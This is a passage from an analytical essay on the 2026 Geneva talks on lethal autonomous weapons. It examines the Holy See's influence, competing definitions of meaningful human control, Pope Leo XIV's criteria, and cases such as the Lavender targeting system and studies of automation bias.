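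The United States argued for a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November, it said that governments could implement such a document immediately and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia raised procedural objections and contended that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The point about revision is fair in a field that changes every few months. But governments can legally set aside a non-binding document, so it gives little protection in the case that worries the Holy See most, in which a state under pressure decides that it must do without human judgment.

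The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. They finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate does not include the word "negotiate" and leaves the instrument's legal form undecided.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-state proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
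| Schialer's draft mandate | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The conference's decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the outcome "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

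The Swiss have some reason to be satisfied. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the experts had to produce only the elements of a possible instrument. Now they must write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. But they have to adopt that recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block it in 2028 as easily as they blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026.

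The Holy See got neither the moratorium nor the prohibitions it sought. The binding agreement it requested is still only one of the outcomes that the experts may recommend.

### What influence the record shows

It is hard to find a case where religious diplomacy changed what governments did. The Holy See's paper is dated the day before the conference was due to end, and diplomats had been negotiating the mandate since October. I found nothing in the published accounts of the decision that can be traced to the paper. Leo's appeal came earlier and reached far more people, but the governments that opposed a treaty in the October vote still opposed one three weeks later.

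Some of the text the experts agreed on resembles what the Holy See has long argued. Under the elements that the group settled in September, which the conference endorsed, nobody can transfer responsibility for using these weapons to a machine. But the ICRC and many governments had been saying the same for years, and the group had accepted the principle by 2019. The Holy See may, in turn, have borrowed from the ICRC on the scope of a ban. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and restricting the rest. The Holy See had been asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, and in its 2026 paper it too singles out those that target people.

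By 2020, Human Rights Watch counted 30 states that wanted a ban, and 15 of them were in Latin America, where most people are Catholic or were brought up Catholic. This suggests that the Church may have had some influence, but Latin American governments also have their own tradition of disarmament, including a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. The list also included Algeria, Egypt, Iraq and Pakistan, where few people are Catholic, and left out Catholic countries such as Poland. Showing that the Church made a difference would require statements from ministers or diplomats that it changed their minds, or instructions that cite its arguments.

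Religious organisations can more plausibly claim to have helped put the subject on the agenda. PAX was among the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which governments and journalists now rely on to count supporters of a treaty. The WCC and the Holy See both called for a ban when very few states did. But secular groups such as Human Rights Watch did at least as much, and the subject might well have reached Geneva without the churches' help.

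When talks on cluster munitions stalled in the CCW, a core group of seven led a separate process that did not require consensus and produced a treaty in 2008. The group consisted of the Holy See, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. The Holy See's influence is much easier to show there than in the talks on autonomous weapons, because it helped run the negotiations. Four of the other six members also belonged to the group that proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons in October 2026, but the Holy See did not.

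A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW would probably not include the United States, Russia or China, which never joined the similar treaty on cluster munitions. It could still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. If the experts fail in 2028, the states that want binding rules may decide to negotiate such a treaty, and the Holy See would then have to choose between submitting another paper and helping to lead the talks.

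## What the traditions add to meaningful human control

Even governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons say that people should control them. Russia said so in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. It added that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An army that defines control for itself can set a very low standard. Anyone who wants a stricter standard has to specify what a person must know, do and have time for before a machine's attack counts as that person's own.

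### Three definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, used it in a paper on British government policy. The group wanted the law to require such control over each individual attack. A second paper that November divided the requirement into three parts. The people responsible must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a deliberate step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. In 2016 the group added that a person who presses a "fire" button without awareness, whenever a computer prompts them to, is not exercising control.

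Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the idea a more exact form in 2018. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

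A landmine fails the first condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A weapon fails the second if the officers who use it do not understand how it works and the designers who do have no say in its use.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. On this account, better technology can increase human control over a weapon by making it respond to more of the reasons its users care about. A munition that detected a school bus and turned away would be under better control than one that a tired operator steered using a blurred picture. Leo XIV could not accept this for killing, because he denies that a machine makes a moral judgment when it selects a target, however competently it does so.

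Diplomats use a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Pakistan explained the two nouns in 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting the attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method. An officer who sees a strike going wrong but cannot abort it lacks control, while one who can abort it but has no idea what the dot on the screen represents cannot exercise judgement.

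### From December 2025 to September 2026

In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states should limit the types of targets a weapon may attack, how long it operates, the area it covers, and the number of attacks it may make on its own. Under the same agreement, a person should assess the legal obligations and give "due regard" to ethical considerations, and states should guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The group set no figures for these limits, so a munition that searched for and attacked tanks across a province for a month might comply if its users could anticipate the effects.

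The chair had moved the phrase about judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The move suggested that control was a new obligation, but breaching it would not have made a weapon illegal. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also objected that the group had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

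That requirement returned in a draft of June 2026, but all four of its words were gone again in September. In Hankyoreh 21's account of the argument, Russia, India and Israel complained that words such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then defined traceability as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct them. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was demanding it.

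Israel also objected to a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using what is known before the attack. The United States called the clause redundant, while Austria said it had long stood in the text without objection from any delegation. Israel is right that commanders have always acted on incomplete information, but uncertainty about who is behind a wall differs from uncertainty about what one's own weapon will do when it gets there.

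| Clause | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Required | Kept as "control and human judgement" |
| Limit on number of attacks | Included | Dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Included | Unclear |
| Ban on weapons with effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Included | Dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
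| Traceable and explainable effects | Absent, restored in June | Absent |
| No change of mission by the weapon alone | Included | Disputed |

The last row is disputed. Hankyoreh 21 counts the clause among the deletions, but in a UN transcript from a few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye explains how it understands such a clause. Either the group removed it that evening or some version survived. UNODA lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption, so delegations had little time to consider the final changes. Austria later complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

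The new word order in the first row matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control" in "control and human judgement", so a machine might exercise control by itself. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep "human judgement and control" for this reason. Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

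The chair gave a more favourable account, telling the preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and that its safeguards depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Review Conference then declined to authorise them.

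### Leo's criteria and requirements

*Magnifica Humanitas* appeared in May 2026, between the two texts. In paragraph 199, Leo sets three criteria for AI in war: personal responsibility, time for judgment and the protection of civilians. He adds three requirements in paragraph 200. People must be able to trace who made each decision. Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). Governments need a shared international framework, which, according to the USCCB's summary, should curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure.

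Each demand suggests an instruction to an officer, though none is written as one. The table's right-hand column shows where secular writers or diplomats have asked for the same thing.

| Leo's demand | A rule an army could follow | Secular counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility (199) | A named officer approves each attack and answers for it | Yes, in the expert group's clauses on accountability |
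| Time for judgment (199) | A minimum time for each approval and a maximum number per shift | **None in the group's texts** |
| Protection of civilians (199) | Attack only military objects, within a set area and period | Yes, in the December text |
| Traceable decisions (200) | Record what the system detected, what it proposed and who approved it | Yes, but only in some drafts |
| Effective and responsible control (200) | The officer can stop the attack, and has a superior who will ask about it | Yes |
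| Self-aware control (200) | The officer explains the decision in their own words and may decline to make it | **None in the group's texts**, and only a partial one elsewhere |
| Shared international framework (200) | A treaty with common reporting | Yes, in the proposed protocol |

Most of the list would be familiar to lawyers in Geneva. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, November 2026), a study by the German parliament's research service, groups the criteria for effective control under five headings: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, real power to intervene, and attribution of responsibility. Real power to intervene requires time, so the fourth heading implies Leo's second criterion. But a state could accept all five headings and still give its officers only a few seconds per target.

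In the encyclical, Leo clearly uses "self-aware" to describe the person in control, not the machine. His October appeal has "informed" in its place, which suggests that he means someone who knows what they are doing. An informed officer knows about the target and the weapon, but a self-aware one also knows that they are about to kill someone and that the decision is theirs. Article 36's remark about pressing a button without awareness comes close to this, as does the Delft philosophers' description of a person who accepts responsibility. Neither includes the belief that the officer must answer to God as well as to a court.

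Other traditions would add rules that neither Leo nor the diplomats include. Vitoria holds that a subject may not fight in a war he believes unjust, so an army that followed Vitoria would protect officers from being penalized for declining to approve a strike. Islamic law requires a payment to the victim's family even when nobody was at fault. The December text covers investigations and accountability at some length but does not provide for compensation. Secular versions of both rules exist, since soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders and some armies voluntarily pay bereaved civilians.

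### A ship and an empty desert

A sea-skimming missile can leave a ship's crew less than two minutes to respond after their radar detects it. If several arrive together, people cannot aim at each in turn, so the captain switches the gun to automatic. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that older defences of this kind are fairly easy to control because the user is in the same place as the weapon, sees the situation change and can turn it off. The target profile, a projectile in the sky, is also simple enough for the operator to understand what might set the weapon off.

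The gun passes the secular tests. Its targets are objects, its range is short, and the captain can limit its use to the minutes of danger. It passes Leo's too, since shooting down a missile is not a decision to kill. The captain exercises judgment earlier, when checking that no friendly aircraft is nearby. That check is essential. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing its target. The crew of two ejected and survived.

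For a loitering munition, the secular limits matter more. Suppose a battalion has watched twenty kilometres of desert for two days and seen only enemy air-defence crews. It launches a munition that will search for radar signals for ninety minutes and destroy itself when it attacks a source. The battalion has limited the target, duration and area, and the munition's design limits it to one attack. The officer who launched it had good information and can explain the decision. Both Delft conditions also seem to hold.

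Paragraph 200 is harder to apply. If the radar runs unattended, the attack kills nobody and Leo has no reason to object. If it has a crew, the answer depends on what counts as the decision to use lethal force. The officer may have made that decision at launch, by judging that any radar in the area belonged to the enemy and that destroying it justified killing its crew. Or the munition may make it later, when it selects a particular radar. Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines favours the second reading, which would forbid the weapon. The first reading is more reasonable here, because nothing the munition detects could change the officer's judgment.

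It stops being reasonable when the officer's information goes out of date. After two days, herders may have camped beside the radar. Neither the encyclical nor the December text helps the officer decide whether ninety minutes is short enough, but the diplomats at least identified duration as something to limit. Article 36 (2025) praised the draft for tying legal compliance to control over a weapon's effects as well as its use. A religious teacher who wants self-aware control in practice needs limits of this kind, because nobody can be aware of deaths in a place they know nothing about.

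### A target list approved in seconds

In the third case, which involves no autonomous weapon, software proposes names, an officer approves each in a few seconds, and a pilot drops the bomb. The expert group's final definition covers systems that attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He thinks the definition might also cover sensors and analytical software that only supply data to a weapon. But an officer who clicks "approve" has presumably intervened. The group's requirement of control would then apply to the munition over an empty desert but not to a list used to bomb people's homes, though the ordinary law of war applies to both.

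The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. After a check of a few hundred names found it right about 90% of the time, the army authorised officers to rely on its lists. One source said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The sources said the army would accept the deaths of fifteen or twenty civilians to kill one junior militant.

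If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those marked were not militants. At twenty seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would have caught a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had sold to a male neighbour. According to the sources, the people marked by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name.

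The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described software that finds unknown members of a group by their resemblance to known ones. He also insisted that people made the decisions.

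Later reporting supports parts of the investigation. *The New York Times* found in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to twenty civilians in a strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. It also reported that the army had used up most of its vetted targets within days and turned to an AI-based system to find more. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed and said it had followed the law. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported that a classified army database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in all. The army disputed the figures, which cannot show how many of the other people died because of Lavender. Some of those people were fighters the army had not named.

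If the officers described their work accurately, the process fails nearly every test in this section. By their account, they lacked the information that Article 36 asks for, and the system tracked patterns in data that only roughly matched the reason for attacking anyone. Nobody had time for judgment, and a man who checks only for a male voice is hardly aware of deciding that someone should die. If the army's account is right, analysts did much more, and the process might pass. A record of how long each officer spent on each name, and what they looked at, would help considerably to settle the matter.

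### Whether people correct the machine

Human control protects nobody if the human always agrees with the machine. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and most then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system. They could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary citizens, and far more people have used AI since then, so the study is now mainly useful as a warning that a little training may be worse than none.

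Two later experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also from 2024, are more worrying. More than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, so that they would take the task seriously. They then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, and had to say which one a particular image had been and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. They had already given an answer before the robot responded, so asking officers to decide before they see the machine's advice will not be enough.

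Professional training does not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had completed a course on using AI six diagnostic cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and doctors have more time and quieter surroundings than officers in a war.

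People may still be useful as a check. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better at the task, but people who were better than the AI improved further with its help.

AI systems have become much more capable since most of those experiments, so the second situation must now be more common. This undermines any argument for human control that depends on accuracy alone. If a classifier eventually becomes more accurate than the officers who check it, their corrections will on balance add errors, and an army interested only in accuracy should remove the officers. Leo's argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

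The experiments also count against complacent versions of his position. An officer who usually defers to a robot that answers at random is exercising no more moral judgment than the robot. A church that accepted such an officer as proof of human control would get neither a machine's accuracy nor a person's conscience. The church's position differs from a rule that a person must be present because it also demands time and self-awareness.

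### Whether anyone can verify self-awareness

A sceptical diplomat will say that a treaty should regulate things an inspector can check, such as ranges, timers and log files, and that nobody can inspect an officer's state of mind. An army could certify that its officers are all fully self-aware even if they were inattentive.

Domestic courts routinely judge states of mind, such as whether a killer intended to kill or whether a patient understood an operation before agreeing to it. They work from evidence such as what the person knew, how long they had to decide, and what they did and said. An army could use similar evidence. After a sample of strikes, it could ask officers why they approved each target and compare their answers with the file.

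A targeting system could also test officers by planting errors. Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. The targeting system could similarly insert proposals that a careful officer ought to reject, such as an ambulance or a man who died last year, and cancel any approved ones before a weapon is released. If officers approved most of the planted ambulances, nobody could seriously claim that they were in control of the system's real proposals.

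Such tests are better at catching officers who aren't paying attention than at showing whether an officer has a conscience. An officer could reject every planted ambulance and still feel nothing about the people he approves for killing. An army might also teach its officers to spot the planted cases, or set a quota of refusals for appearances. And a government that runs honest tests has no way to prove it to a rival that suspects it of cheating, especially if both keep their logs secret.

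The objection therefore holds against "self-aware" as a treaty term, but a treaty can still require the conditions without which self-awareness is impossible, including a minimum time, access to the underlying evidence and freedom to refuse. Religious law often works this way. Maimonides could not know whether a witness was honest, so he required two witnesses who had seen the killing and let the judges question them. Whatever such rules cannot secure is left to the officer's own conscience and to those who train it, including military chaplains.

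### Religious reasons in law for everyone

The other objection is that Leo's case begins with a God who made human beings in his image, but a treaty would bind atheists, Buddhists and states that reject any established religion. It seems wrong to restrict how they defend themselves because of a belief they do not share.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this objection its standard form. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that when citizens use the state's power over one another on fundamental matters, they owe one another "public reasons", which people of every reasonable outlook could accept. A few years later he relaxed the rule, allowing people to bring religious arguments into politics at any time if they supply public reasons in due course. He also extended the idea to relations between peoples, so it has some bearing on treaties.

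Critics think the rule treats believers unfairly. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, argued that many religious people think they ought to base their political decisions on their faith, and that asking them to set it aside interferes with their freedom to practise it. Martin Luther King cited Augustine and Aquinas against segregation laws from a jail cell in Birmingham, and few people now object to his having done so. Jürgen Habermas, who was not religious, proposed a compromise in which people may use religious arguments freely in public debate, but someone must translate them into secular language before parliaments and courts rely on them, and secular citizens should help with the translation.

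The objection is also weaker against a treaty than against a domestic law, because a treaty binds only governments that consent to it, and they may consent for any reason. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights after the Second World War, on condition that nobody asked them why.

The traditions' claims are not difficult to translate into secular terms. "Every person bears God's image" becomes "every person has equal worth". The demand for a conscience becomes a demand that whoever decides on a killing can weigh reasons against it and be called to account. Traceability, time and protection for civilians hardly need translating. The Holy See has been making such translations in Geneva for years, and much of its latest paper could have come from the ICRC. Most of the conclusions have secular grounds,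 which answers the objection that law needs them.

Translating the position into secular terms weakens it in at least one respect, though whether that is a loss depends on whether the religious view is right. Leo's rule against machines making lethal decisions allows no exceptions for good results. Its secular version usually rests on dignity or the risk of error, and most people who accept those reasons will weigh them against lives saved, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do. Unlike a believer, a government that adopted the rule for secular reasons would have grounds to drop it once machines became accurate enough.

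The translated version also leaves out the moral harm that killing does to the person who kills. Suppose an officer approves a name in two seconds without reading the file, and the target turns out to be an enemy commander whom the law allowed him to attack. No civilian has died, so there is no victim to compensate and probably nothing to prosecute. Aquinas would still call the judgment rash, because the officer condemned a man without evidence and was right by luck. The Norman bishops would have given him a penance even if he had read the whole file. A secular army can discipline the officer for breaking procedure, because his carelessness may kill a civilian next time, but it has no settled way of telling him that he has already wronged himself.

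Translation removes some things that are better left behind, such as the lesser protection that classical Jewish and Muslim law gave to outsiders. A rule restated in terms of equal worth covers outsiders too. Many Jewish and Muslim scholars now read their own sources that way, partly because they have had to explain those sources to people outside the faith.
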